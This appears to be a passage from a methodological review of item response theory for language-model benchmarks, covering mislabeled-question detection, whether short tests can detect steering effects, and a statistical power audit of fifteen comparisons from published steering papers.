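Right/wrong scores and probabilities may not measure the same thing. Takayama and Shimizu combined two public sets of MMLU results that had 22 models in common. Those models tended to get higher ability estimates from right/wrong scores than from probabilities. Temperature probably explains much of the difference, because the right/wrong scores were collected at temperature zero, where a model that gives the correct answer a 60% probability always picks it and scores 1.

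Wrong answers contain information too. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, built on a model that gives each answer option $k$ its own curve:

$$P_k = \frac{e^{a_k\theta + c_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j\theta + c_j}}$$

Here $c_k$ is the option's general appeal and $a_k$ determines how that appeal changes with ability. In one science question, the correct answer is the Sun, and models with partial knowledge tend to choose Saturn. Choosing Saturn therefore suggests more ability than choosing another wrong answer. Fei and colleagues added terms for quirks of language models, such as a preference for option A regardless of its content.

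Across 189 models and 31,554 questions, accounting for which wrong option a model preferred roughly doubled the average information per question, so in theory a test could reach the same precision with half as many questions. The method also predicted new models' answers better than versions of IRT that score answers only as right or wrong, even when calibrated on as few as five models.

In the study's best-known result, a selection of 41 questions ranked new models in nearly the same order as the full bank. The Kendall correlation was 0.85, so about 7.5% of model pairs appeared in the opposite order. These were probably mostly pairs of similar models, which are the hardest to tell apart when comparing two methods.

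The method needs the probability of every option, and Fei and colleagues collected these with reasoning switched off. For models that reason before answering, *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the length of the reasoning to estimate ability. In its data on more than 80 open models and four sets of math problems, more capable models tended to write longer reasoning, and including length made the ability estimates more precise. However, this approach may overestimate the ability of a wordy model.

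### Finding faulty questions

Strong models normally do better than weak ones on a question. If the answer key is wrong, they often do worse, because they more often give the true answer, which is marked wrong. The two-parameter model usually gives such a question a very low discrimination, so an adaptive test avoids it. Hofmann and colleagues checked this on MMLU questions that people had reviewed for errors. A random test of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive test.

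Low discrimination doesn't prove a mistake, however, because a question may also be far too hard or test something that has little to do with the rest of the benchmark. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a more specific signal. Their four-parameter model includes a ceiling, the chance that an extremely able model would agree with the answer key. They fitted each question twice, with the ceiling fixed at 100% and at 0%. A question is suspicious if the 0% version fits the answers better.

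They applied this to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, leaving out those with no clear best answer, 95% were mislabeled. Ranking questions by low discrimination in the two-parameter model gave 72.5%. Simply counting how many of the ten most able models answered differently from the answer key gave 91.5%, so most of the benefit is available without IRT.

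These percentages call for some caution because Land and Bikel identified mislabeled questions by having GPT-5.4 combine the judgments of several strong models, and the indicator is also meant to detect questions on which strong models disagree with the answer key. If strong models share a misconception, both methods would flag a correct key as an error.

Land and Bikel read the flagged questions and found three common problems. Some benchmarks assign labels by a mechanical rule that misses the point of the question, some contain errors copied from older datasets, and some include questions with more than one defensible answer. The preferred answer to one question about business etiquette in Japan was that women are expected to lead meetings.

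### Where the method breaks

A single ability score can't adequately describe performance on a test that measures several abilities. Hofmann and colleagues at first fitted one scale to all six benchmarks and followed the model Amber-6.7B through its training. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell, but its estimated ability on the same questions rose. The common scale had given the most weight to questions that tracked general progress, which hid the loss of truthfulness. Fitting each benchmark separately solved the problem in that case, but a single benchmark can also test several abilities, as MMLU does with subjects from law to algebra.

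Questions that all models pass or all models fail provide no information about discrimination. Land and Bikel dropped 8% of their questions because all the generative models had given the same answer. Such questions can still matter when new models are tested. Questions that no calibration model has solved all get the same maximum difficulty, and a stronger new model soon reaches them in an adaptive test, which then has no way to rank them by difficulty. Filters also remove questions that nearly every model passes, though a model damaged by steering or editing might fail them.

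Item parameters also depend on the population of models used to estimate them. In Takayama and Shimizu's MMLU data, the average discrimination was 1.93 for high school government and politics but only 0.16 for high school mathematics, where 121 of 270 questions had a discrimination of zero. The models were mostly older open-weight ones that answered without reasoning first. The low mathematics values may therefore reflect near-guessing more than any fault in the questions, and current reasoning models might produce quite different curves.

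Li and colleagues tested on ARC how well a calibration transfers to other models. When they left all 321 Mixtral-family models out of the calibration, the average error in those models' estimated scores rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. It rose by the same amount for models released after those in the calibration set, and the error in ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126. This is a moderate loss, but the later models came out within months of the others. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail easy questions but solve hard ones, and recommend recalibrating regularly with newer models.

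## Whether items chosen to measure ability can detect an intervention

Researchers use item response theory to pick questions that separate strong models from weak ones. A test of steering needs questions that separate a model from its steered copy, and these may be different. Suppose two science questions are equally hard for unsteered models, so a calibrated item bank treats them as interchangeable, but only one contains a misleading hint from the user. A steering vector that makes the model more agreeable may cause it to answer that question incorrectly without changing its answer to the other.

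Shortened benchmarks are especially likely to misstate the effect of steering. Maia Polo and colleagues kept one MMLU question to represent each group of roughly 140 with similar item parameters. If steering flips a kept question from right to wrong, the weighted score falls by about a percentage point, regardless of how steering affects the other questions in that group.

### Differential item functioning

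An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if respondents from two groups have the same level of the trait but different chances of giving a particular response. For example, there is evidence that the survey item "cries easily" does not indicate depression equally well in boys and girls. In a steering test, the two groups are the steered and unsteered versions of a model, and an item shows DIF if steering changes the answer by more or less than the change in the trait would predict.

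A simple model separates the average effect from the effects on single items:

$$\log\frac{P_i}{1-P_i} = \theta + b_i + (\beta + \zeta_i)\,T$$

Here $P_i$ is the chance of, say, a sycophantic answer to item $i$, $\theta$ is the unsteered model's level of sycophancy, and $b_i$ is the item's easiness, or how readily it draws such an answer. $T$ is 1 with steering and 0 without. $\beta$ is the average effect of steering, and $\zeta_i$ is how far the effect on item $i$ departs from that average. The unit is the log-odds, also called the logit. (Language models' raw output scores have the same name but are something else.)

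### The floor on what a short test can detect

Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, give the standard error of the average effect when item effects have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the test has $I$ items:

$$SE = \sqrt{V + \sigma^2/I}$$

$V$ is the variance that would remain if every item responded equally. It shrinks with more participants in a trial with people, and with more answers per item in a test of one model. The other term shrinks only with more items, just as the variance between behaviors shrinks only with more behaviors.

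With 30 items and a $\sigma$ of 0.5, that term alone gives a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.091. The minimum detectable effect is therefore at least $2.8 \times 0.091$, or about 0.26 logits. In the worked example, the drop from 45% to 40% is about 0.20 logits, so a 30-item test could not detect it with 80% power however many repeated answers were collected, and at least 47 items would be needed.

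| SD of item effects | Floor with 30 items | Floor with 100 items | Floor with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 logits | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 logits | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 logits | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

As with any fixed set of items, a company that cares only about its own 30 prompts can ignore the floor.

Steering effects seem to vary at least this much across items, because steering moved many items in the wrong direction in Braun and colleagues' tests. If item effects follow a normal distribution and 30% have the wrong sign, their standard deviation is about 1.9 times the average effect.

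Readers can also check a published result without item-level data. Solving the formula for $\sigma$ gives the amount of item variation that would make a significant effect nonsignificant:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{I\left[\left(\frac{\beta}{1.96}\right)^2 - V\right]}$$

Gilbert and colleagues give the example of an effect of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1. A $\sigma$ of 0.52 is enough to make this effect nonsignificant on a 20-item test, and 0.37 is enough on a 10-item test. Both values are within the range they found in 20 datasets from randomized trials. In the most extreme dataset, allowing for item effects more than quadrupled the standard error.

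### Antidepressants as a precedent

The clearest worked example comes from medicine. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) pooled 24 trials that compared SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, with a placebo. It used ratings of 5,313 patients at six weeks on the 17 items of the Hamilton depression scale, which cover symptoms such as low mood, guilt, insomnia and weight loss.

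A model that assumed the same effect on every item estimated an average effect of −0.224 logits, with a standard error of 0.027 (negative values mean fewer symptoms). A model that let the effect vary by item estimated an average of −0.204 and a standard deviation of 0.18 across items. Its standard error was 0.052, which matches the formula above, $\sqrt{0.027^2 + 0.034/17} = 0.052$. This increase in the standard error loses about as much precision as removing three quarters of the patients would. The 95% prediction interval for the effect on an item about another symptom of depression ran from −0.58 to +0.17, so the drugs might make some unlisted symptoms worse.

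Six of the 17 items form a well-known short version of the scale, the HDRS-6. The effect was −0.38 on those six and −0.11 on the other eleven, and this split explained half of the variance in item effects. With the same drug and the same patients, the measured effect would be nearly twice as large on the short version as on the full scale.

The short version's designers chose its items before modern SSRIs existed, so they could not have picked them to favor those drugs. Side effects may explain part of the gap. SSRIs can disturb sleep, appetite and sexual function, and the full scale counts all three as symptoms of depression. Some other antidepressants improve sleep and appetite, so the full scale could overstate their effect on depression. Similarly, a vector that makes a model terse might lower its score on a sycophancy test partly because short answers have less room for praise.

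Education trials show the same thing on a larger scale. In *Heterogeneity of item-treatment interactions masks complexity and generalizability in randomized controlled trials*, Ahmed, Bertling and colleagues analyzed over seven million answers from 15 trials in low- and middle-income countries. In one extreme case, one item accounted for nearly 40% of the measured effect. Of the trials with significant effects, 41% were compatible with no effect once the analysis allowed for variation between items.

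An average effect of zero can also hide effects on individual items. *Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, by Gilbert, Kim and Miratrix, describes a literacy program for about 8,000 third graders that had no detectable average effect but did change results at the item level.

### Effects that vary between respondents

Variation between items makes the estimate of the average effect less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the items are a fair sample. Variation between respondents, however, can bias some IRT methods. *Causal Inference with Latent Outcomes* (Stoetzer, Zhou and Steenbergen, 2024) proposed a hierarchical IRT model that estimates the item curves and the treatment's effect on the trait together. The model assumes that the treatment moves every respondent by the same amount.

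Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, simulated what happens when a treatment does not raise everyone's latent trait by the same amount. Each respondent had five measurements with 13 levels each. Hierarchical item response theory (IRT) estimated the effect correctly when the treatment raised everyone's trait by exactly 2, but the estimate was substantially biased when the increase varied around 2 with a standard deviation of 1.

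Some of that bias may come from a change of units, though a reader who takes the estimate at face value is still misled. The method sets the spread of the trait to 1 in both groups, but the varying effect raised the treated group's spread to about 1.4. In units of the pooled spread, an average effect of 2 is about 1.6.

In a steering study, the respondents are models. A test of one model has no variation between respondents, so the problem doesn't arise. Pooling several models does create it, because steering effects differ a lot between models, as Da Silva and colleagues found. Estimating the effect separately for each model and then averaging avoids the assumption that the effect is the same for all of them.

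### IRT's reply and its conditions

Item response theory (IRT) supports selecting items by discrimination if steering only moves a model along the ability scale. A steered model with an ability of 0.5 would then answer every question as an ordinary model with that ability would. In the two-parameter model, a change of $\tau$ in ability changes the log-odds of a correct answer by $a\tau$, where $a$ is the item's discrimination. A loss of 0.3 in ability lowers the log-odds by 0.6 on an item with a discrimination of 2, but by only 0.06 on one with a discrimination of 0.2. Under this assumption, the items that best separate ordinary models are also the most responsive to steering, so a short test made of them is the right one to use.

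Whether items chosen to measure ability can detect an intervention depends on what Fu and Green call the exclusion restriction, which requires that the treatment change the answers only by changing the trait. Their other conditions are easier to meet. Each item has to reflect the trait to some extent, treatment has to be random, and one respondent's treatment must not affect another's answers. Random assignment isn't a problem for steering, because the same model can answer every item with and without the steering vector.

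The exclusion restriction is much more doubtful. Some of Tan and colleagues' vectors seem to have worked partly by making the model favor one answer label, which has nothing to do with the behavior. The restriction also matters more for a shortened benchmark than for a full one, because the predictions that replace the missing questions are wrong if steering changes anything besides ability.

*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (2020) points out that a treatment may act directly on the separate measurements even when a model with a single underlying trait fits them well. *Causal Parameter Moderation* (2026) notes that a treatment can change the items' parameters as well as the average level of the trait. For example, after steering, a question might become harder or stop separating strong models from weak ones.

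Researchers can test part of this by fitting the model twice, once with the same measurement parameters for both groups and once with separate ones. Fu and Green did this for an experiment in which canvassers talked with voters about immigration. With 1,578 respondents, the comparison gave a p-value of 0.17, which they read as a possible concern but not a decisive one. A steering team should be at least as cautious, because a nonsignificant DIF test doesn't prove equal measurement, just as a nonsignificant drop in accuracy doesn't prove that steering did no damage.

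If a steering vector lowers a weak model's score more than a strong model's, weak models may be more fragile, or the vector may do more damage to questions of a certain difficulty, on which the two models started with different scores. Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues, in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects*, prove that total scores can't distinguish these two explanations, while item-level data can. In their data from a second-grade reading program, the apparent difference in the program's effect on strong and weak pupils came from the items. An adaptive test makes the two explanations harder to separate because it gives the models questions of different difficulty.

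IRT has one advantage that doesn't depend on how researchers choose the items. Many studies report effects in standard deviations of the score, and random measurement error inflates that standard deviation. Gilbert found in *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference* that scoring a test first and then estimating the effect therefore gives smaller standardized effects than a latent variable model. With a reliability of 0.81, the effect looks 10% too small. Effects in percentage points, like those in the worked example, don't have this problem.

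### How standard IRT loses the benefit of pairing

A steered model and its original can answer the same questions, whereas each patient in a drug trial takes either the drug or the placebo. The earlier calculations relied heavily on this pairing. Standard IRT would treat the two models as respondents with separate abilities and assume that their answers are independent given those abilities and the item parameters. But a mildly steered model repeats most of the original's mistakes, including odd ones that neither ability nor difficulty explains.

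The earlier capability example had 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.8, so the variance of the paired difference was 0.084. Suppose differences in difficulty account for a correlation of 0.3 and the rest comes from shared quirks. Under the IRT assumption, the variance would be $2 \times 0.21 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.294$, which is 3.5 times as large. Showing that the loss is below 2 points would then seem to require about 4,500 questions, although 1,300 are enough.

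The remedy is to add a term for each question, with the same value for both versions of the model. The easiness $b_i$ already serves as this term if a team estimates it from this model's own answers, but not if the team takes it from a calibration on hundreds of other models. The simplest solution is to use IRT only to choose the questions, give both versions the same ones, and analyze the paired differences.

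### Three selection rules

A team that wants 100 items from a bank of thousands can choose them by how much information they give about the trait, by how much the intervention changed their results in a pilot, or by stratified random sampling. In stratified sampling, the team divides the bank into groups by topic and difficulty, draws items at random from each group, and weights each group's results by the group's size.

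| Selection rule | What the test estimates | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the trait | The change in ability, if the exclusion restriction holds; otherwise only the effect on items that separate ordinary models | Ranking models, or detecting a general loss of ability |
| Response in a pilot | The effect on the most responsive items | Finding out whether, and where, an intervention does anything |
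| Stratified random sampling | The average effect over the whole bank | Estimating how large an effect or side effect is |

Stratified sampling is the safe default, and it is more precise when the strata explain more of the variance in item effects. If they explain half, as the subscale did for antidepressants, the floor for 30 items falls from 0.26 to 0.18 logits.

Choosing responsive items can badly mislead, even though it makes a small test look powerful, as the worked example shows. Suppose again that on 25% of prompts A gives sycophantic answers 75% of the time and B 25%, that these rates are reversed on another 15%, and that the two methods have equal rates on the rest. A pilot runs each of the 1,070 prompts once per method, and the team keeps the 211 on which only A's answer was sycophantic.

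| Prompts and answers used to estimate the gap | Expected gap |
|---|---|
| The 211 chosen prompts, pilot answers | 100 points |
| The 211 chosen prompts, new answers | 33 points |
| New prompts drawn at random | 5 points |

Collecting new answers to the same prompts removes the part of the exaggeration that comes from lucky answers in the pilot. The remaining gap of 33 points is real, but only for these prompts, because the team selected prompts on which B tends to do better. More answers will just confirm that gap, and only new prompts bring the estimate back to 5 points.

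Ignoring the direction of the difference helps but doesn't solve the problem. If the team keeps all 368 prompts on which the methods disagreed, the expected gap with new answers is still about 9 points. The team can safely use a pilot to choose topics or strata, as long as the final test draws new items at random within them and weights each stratum properly.

### Validating a short test

The item banks in the previous section come from ability benchmarks, and their accuracy in predicting ordinary models' scores is a poor guide to how well they measure steering effects. A short test for interventions should be validated separately, by checking that it gives about the same effect as the full bank for interventions that weren't used to choose its items.

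A team could start with a few dozen interventions, including several steering methods at several strengths and some edits. It should also include a random vector that ought to do nothing and a vector strong enough to break the model. The team would then run them all on the full item bank, set some interventions aside, and use the rest to build the short test. It should set aside whole methods, because two strengths of one vector probably change many of the same answers. Li and colleagues' test on Mixtral models similarly left out an entire model family.

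For each intervention set aside, the team then compares the effect on the short test with the effect on the remaining items in the bank. Including the short test's items on both sides would overstate the agreement.

Suppose the short test has 100 of the worked example's 1,070 prompts. With one answer per prompt from each method, answer noise alone would put an error of about 5 points on the measured gap, enough to hide most real disagreement. With 20 answers per prompt, that error falls to about 1 point. Even with unlimited answers, the gap on 100 randomly chosen prompts would typically differ from the gap on the full bank by about 3 points. Selecting prompts carefully is worthwhile only if it makes that difference clearly smaller.

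Short-test effects can correlate perfectly with full-test effects and still be the wrong size. A short test that doubled every effect, for example, could give the wrong answer about whether a loss is within a 2-point margin. The team should therefore report the correlation along with the average difference, the typical size of the error, and how often the short test's 95% interval contains the full-test effect.

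The sample size for these correlations is the number of interventions. With 10 interventions, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.98. With 40, the interval is 0.82 to 0.95. These intervals assume that the interventions are independent, so testing one steering vector at ten strengths provides much less information than testing ten different methods.

Even two well-validated short tests may give different results. Fu and Green (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects on Latent Outcomes*, show that studies with different measurements can report different effects when the true effect on the trait is identical. In their simulations, common ways of combining measurements into one score created such false differences. They recommend that studies share at least one measurement so that researchers can put the others on a common scale.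 For steering, the shared measurement could be a fixed random sample of a few hundred prompts per behavior, provided that nobody uses those prompts to build or tune a vector.

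## How well published steering comparisons were powered

In 2020, Card and colleagues set the precedent for auditing statistical power in language research. They used test-set sizes and typical gains from published work to calculate how likely such comparisons were to detect a real gain. For several tasks in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, most attempts to beat the best existing model had too few test items. Translation test sets of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a one-point gain in BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. The usual human-rating study was too small to detect the modest differences that researchers often look for.

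Nobody appears to have published a similar audit of steering papers. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) objected in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that steering evaluations relied mainly on subjective demonstrations. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AXBENCH* that existing steering benchmarks covered a few methods "at merely toy scales", but neither group calculated power.

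This section uses the formulas from earlier sections to audit 15 comparisons from seven papers. The papers were chosen because they are influential or recent and describe their tests in some detail, so the audit can't show how common low power is in the field.

### Two tests for each comparison

A comparison passes the design test if it had 80% power to detect a 5-point gap in a yes/no rate. For graded scores, such as a judge's rating or an answer's probability, the target is an average paired difference of 0.2 times the standard deviation of those differences, which takes $(2.8/0.2)^2 = 196$ items. This target is lenient because the 5-point gap in the worked example is only about 0.09 standard deviations.

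A comparison passes the gap test if the reported gap is more than 2.8 standard errors from zero. This is the strict standard Kotawala used to count pairs of models as resolved, not a second measure of power. A gap that passes is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the estimate of its size may still be imprecise.

Papers rarely report the correlation between two methods' scores, which often leaves only a range for the standard error. The top of the range assumes uncorrelated scores, since a negative correlation is unlikely when both methods answer the same items. For yes/no scores, the bottom assumes that every disagreement favors the same method. In that case, two methods 5 points apart disagree on 5% of items, the variance of the per-item difference is $0.05 - 0.05^2 = 0.0475$, and the comparison needs about 150 items. A yes/no comparison with one answer per item and fewer than 150 items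 therefore fails the design test whatever the correlation.

If graded scores run from 0 to $M$ and average $\mu$, their variance can't exceed $\mu(M-\mu)$, which it reaches when every score is either 0 or $M$. This also limits the standard error, so a reader can calculate the minimum number of standard errors in a gap even when a paper reports only averages.

The verdict is "yes" or "no" if the answer is the same over the whole possible range, and "cannot be determined" otherwise. Both tests treat only the items as a sample, so a "yes" doesn't apply to behaviors the researchers left out.

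### Pres and colleagues: 50 prompts and shifts of 0.01

Pres and colleagues tested two steering methods on Llama 2 7B Chat: Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues, and Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which shifts the output of selected attention heads toward truthful answers. They took 50 open-ended prompts per dataset and had GPT-4 write two continuations for each, one that matched the target behavior and one that opposed it. They then measured how steering changed the likelihood the model assigned to each continuation.

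The score used by Pres and colleagues has two parts, the average rise for matching continuations and the average fall for opposing ones. They calculated it on the 25%, 50% and 75% of continuations for which the unsteered model showed the weakest preference for the target behavior. On the 25% subset, ITI scored 0.08 on both parts. The sycophancy vector, tested on truthful and false statements, scored 0.01 on both parts, and they concluded that it had "virtually no effect on model preferences".

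The hardest quarter of the 50 continuations contains 12 or 13, and the largest subset contains about 38. The design test requires 196, so the comparison fails it. The gap test is undecided because the results table gives no uncertainties. For a shift of 0.01 to be at least 2.8 standard errors on the hardest quarter, the standard deviation of the shifts on individual continuations would have to be below about 0.013. On the largest subset, the limit is about 0.022.

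The sycophancy result is a null claim, so its value depends on which effects it can rule out. If the individual shifts had a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95% interval on the hardest quarter would run from about −0.02 to 0.04. That interval would include both no effect and an effect half the size of ITI's.

The way the score is rescaled adds error that the usual standard error would miss. Before comparing the likelihoods, Pres and colleagues rescaled each set by the average likelihood of two continuations, the most likely opposing one and the least likely matching one. If steering changes the likelihood of either one unusually, every score in the set shifts. When scores are near 1, a 1% change in that average shifts them by about 0.01.

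Selecting extreme cases also favors positive scores, because any intervention that slightly reshuffles the likelihoods will tend to pull the most extreme ones back toward the average. If the likelihoods before and after steering had a correlation of 0.95 and the same spread, the hardest quarter would move in the intended direction by about 0.06 standard deviations, even if the vector were unrelated to the behavior. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of a small score comes from this effect.

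### Genesis Steering: 100 prompts with standard errors

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, asked which examples make the best steering vector for refusal and proposed using refused and answered requests from the model's own fine-tuning data. They tested this on Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data is public, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of five benchmarks had 100 prompts, and the models answered each prompt once at each steering strength, always picking the most probable next word.

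The paper gives a standard error for every rate, which makes it unusually easy to check. One of its benchmarks, XSTest, contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Tülu refused 16% of these without steering and 56% with the vector from the WildGuardMix dataset at a steering strength of 2. The table compares that vector with five others at the same strength.

| Source of the other vector | Refusal rate | Gap | Standard errors if uncorrelated | Standard errors with the best possible pairing | More than 2.8? |
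|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 50% | 6 points | 0.8 | 2.5 | no |
| HH-RLHF | 46% | 10 points | 1.4 | 3.3 | cannot be determined |
| Do-Not-Answer | 41% | 15 points | 2.1 | 4.2 | cannot be determined |
| CoCoNot, all examples from Tülu's own data | 30% | 26 points | 3.8 | 5.9 | yes |
| Random direction | 16% | 40 points | 6.4 | 8.2 | yes |

With 100 yes/no items, a gap below 8 points cannot pass the test, no matter how often the two vectors produce the same answer. Readers could probably tell whether the gaps in the second and third rows pass if the paper reported how many prompts each pair of vectors produced different answers on.

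Bodin and colleagues rank the vectors by an overall score called steerability. A vector "flips" a prompt if it produces the desired response, without gibberish, at any tested strength. Steerability is the average of two shares: harmful requests flipped to an answer and harmless requests flipped to a refusal. The measure is lenient because each prompt has up to a dozen chances to flip, and different prompts can flip at different settings. A random direction scored 0.18 on Tülu.

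On Llama, vectors from the three datasets in Tülu's fine-tuning mixture beat vectors from four other datasets by 0.090, which is nine times the standard error of 0.010. But that standard error covers only variation from the choice of prompts, and the claim is about kinds of dataset. Treating the seven datasets as the sample gives a standard error of about 0.065, so the gap is only 1.4 standard errors. One weak dataset, Do-Not-Answer, accounts for more than half of the gap.

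The paper also tests ways to guess which examples a model saw in training, for cases where the fine-tuning data is secret. On Tülu, the best such selection scored 0.014 higher than random selections of the same size, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.029. The design was precise enough to detect a difference of about 0.02, but the observed gap is only 1.8 standard errors. Ten random selections scored between 0.949 and 0.981, and one of them scored higher than the chosen examples, which scored 0.979.

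The standard errors do not account for mistakes by the judge model. On harmless requests, the judge marked 46% of answers as refusals, while a simple search for refusal phrases found 34%. If the judge overcounts refusals equally for every vector, the comparisons between vectors change little, but Bodin and colleagues did not test whether it does.

### Large suites and small sets of questions

AxBench is much larger, with 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the steering strength and five others to score the result, which avoids the bias from choosing a setting on the test items. A judge model rated how well each answer included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. Wu and colleagues combined the three ratings into a score from 0 to 2. With this many concepts, the design can detect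 a difference of 0.13 standard deviations.

The best-known result is that asking for the concept in the prompt works better than steering. On one set of concepts for Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored 1.075 and the best steering method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.630. Even if the scores had the largest variance the scale allows, that gap would be more than seven standard errors.

The benchmark's other well-known result is that vectors from sparse autoencoders did worse than simple difference-in-means vectors. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break activations into many separate features without labeled examples. A difference-in-means vector is the average activation with a concept minus the average without it. On the 9B model, the sparse autoencoder vectors scored 0.191 and the difference-in-means vectors scored 0.322, a gap of at least 3.1 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. On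 the 2B model, the scores were 0.151 and 0.178, and we can't tell from the averages alone whether that gap is real.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, introduced A-PSR, the token-by-token method that also appears in SteerScope, and reported a new best score on AxBench. On the 9B model, A-PSR beat prompting by 0.045, scoring 1.120 against 1.075. The prompting score comes from the original AxBench paper, while a breakdown of scores in Heyman and Vandeputte's appendix puts prompting at 1.054. The choice of baseline matters here because the two prompting scores differ by 0.021, almost half the margin.

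The A-PSR evaluation also covers three personality traits, using the framework from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which has 20 test questions per trait and ten sampled answers per question. That gives 600 answers but only 60 questions. At equal coherence, A-PSR beat prompting on all three models, by 12.3, 1.0 and 0.7 points out of 100. With 60 questions, a 0.7-point gap passes only if the question-level differences have a standard deviation below 2 points, which seems unlikely with sampled answers. The 12.3-point gap would pass with a standard deviation of up to 34 points.

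The same 60 questions are more than enough for a different comparison. On Llama-3.2-3B, the original *Persona Vectors* method scored 46.1 at a coherence of 80, and a simpler single-layer method related to A-PSR scored 91.1. The 45-point gap is at least six standard errors.

*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) reports its statistics more fully than any of the other papers. Psychologists often induce a mood by having people write about an event, such as one that made them grateful. Fan had Llama-3.1-8B play 100 real survey participants and tested whether adding a steering vector could replace the writing task. Fan paired every comparison by persona and reported an effect size, a t value, and p-values before and after correction.

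One of Fan's results is borderline. A vector for feeling in control raised the model's reported sense of control more than the matching writing task did (t = 2.84). The difference passes the gap test, but Holm's correction for 39 comparisons raises its p-value from 0.006 to 0.067. In another comparison, a weak gratitude vector and the writing task had nearly the same effect on a related feeling, elevation. Fan doesn't claim that the two are equivalent, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.16 to 0.24 standard deviations.

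*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) steered QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on block-stacking puzzles that replaced the usual terms with unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up". Subtracting the model's learned representations of these words lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones. Suppose this test used the 100 puzzles and 14 sets of words from the paper's main steering experiment, and all 1,400 combinations were independent. The gap would then be 1.6 standard errors if results under the two subtractions were uncorrelated, and 3.6 if their correlation was 0.8. But answers to the same puzzle, or with the same set of words, probably resemble each other, which would tend to make the standard error larger. The 2.9 points also come from the best choice of layers, and selecting the best result tends to exaggerate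 the effect.

### Fifteen comparisons

In each row, both conditions used the same questions, prompts, personas or concepts. The results from 2023 and 2024 show how influential early papers tested steering, but they don't describe what current methods can do.

| Comparison | Items | Gap | Uncertainty given with the gap | Passes design test | Gap in standard errors | Passes gap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
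| Panickssery and colleagues, 2023 (history): subtracting the sycophancy vector, or no steering | 1 behavior, 50 questions, answer probabilities | 7 points | none | no | at least 0.7 | cannot be determined |
| Same vector's effect on MMLU | 570 questions, answer probabilities | 5 points | none | yes | at least 1.7 | cannot be determined |
| Pres and colleagues, 2024 (history): ITI or no steering, truthfulness | 1 behavior, 12 or 13 of 50 prompts, text likelihoods | 0.08 | none | no | unknown | cannot be determined |
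| Same study: sycophancy vector or no steering, truthfulness | 1 behavior, 12 or 13 of 50 prompts, text likelihoods | 0.01 | none | no | unknown | cannot be determined |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025: prompting or ReFT-r1, 9B model | 500 concepts, 5 instructions each | 0.445 of 2 | none | yes | at least 7.3 | yes |
| Same study: difference-in-means or sparse autoencoder, 2B model | 500 concepts, 5 instructions each | 0.027 of 2 | none | yes | at least 0.8 | cannot be determined |
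| Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026: *Persona Vectors* method or single-layer relative of A-PSR, traits, Llama-3.2-3B | 3 traits, 20 questions each, 10 answers per question | 45 points | none | no | at least 6.1 | yes |
| Same study: A-PSR or prompting, traits, Llama-3.1-8B | 3 traits, 20 questions each, 10 answers per question | 0.7 points | none | no | at least 0.2 | cannot be determined |
| Same study: A-PSR or prompting, AxBench, 9B model | 500 concepts, 5 instructions each | 0.045 of 2 | none | yes | at least 0.7 | cannot be determined |
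| Bodin and colleagues, 2026: WildGuardMix or HH-RLHF, refusals on XSTest | 1 behavior, 100 prompts, 1 answer each | 10 points | standard error of each rate | no | 1.4 to 3.3 | cannot be determined |
| Same study: datasets inside or outside Tülu's mixture, Llama | 1 behavior, 500 prompts, 1 answer per strength | 0.090 | standard error | yes | 9.0 | yes |
| Same study: selected or random examples, Tülu | 1 behavior, 500 prompts, 1 answer per strength | 0.014 | 95% interval | yes | 1.8 | no |
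| Fan, 2026: writing about gratitude or a neutral topic, effect on elevation | 100 personas, 1 answer each | 0.66 standard deviations | t value and p-values | no | 6.6 | yes |
| Same study: in-control vector or matching writing task | 99 personas, 1 answer each | 0.28 standard deviations | t value and p-values | no | 2.84 | yes |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2026: learned or shuffled representations | up to 100 puzzles in 14 wordings | 2.9 points | none | cannot be determined | about 1.6 to 3.6 | cannot be determined |

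Six comparisons pass the design test, eight fail it, and one is undetermined. Five pass the gap test, one fails it, and nine are undetermined because their papers don't report the standard error of the paired difference. The researchers could have calculated it from scores they already had.

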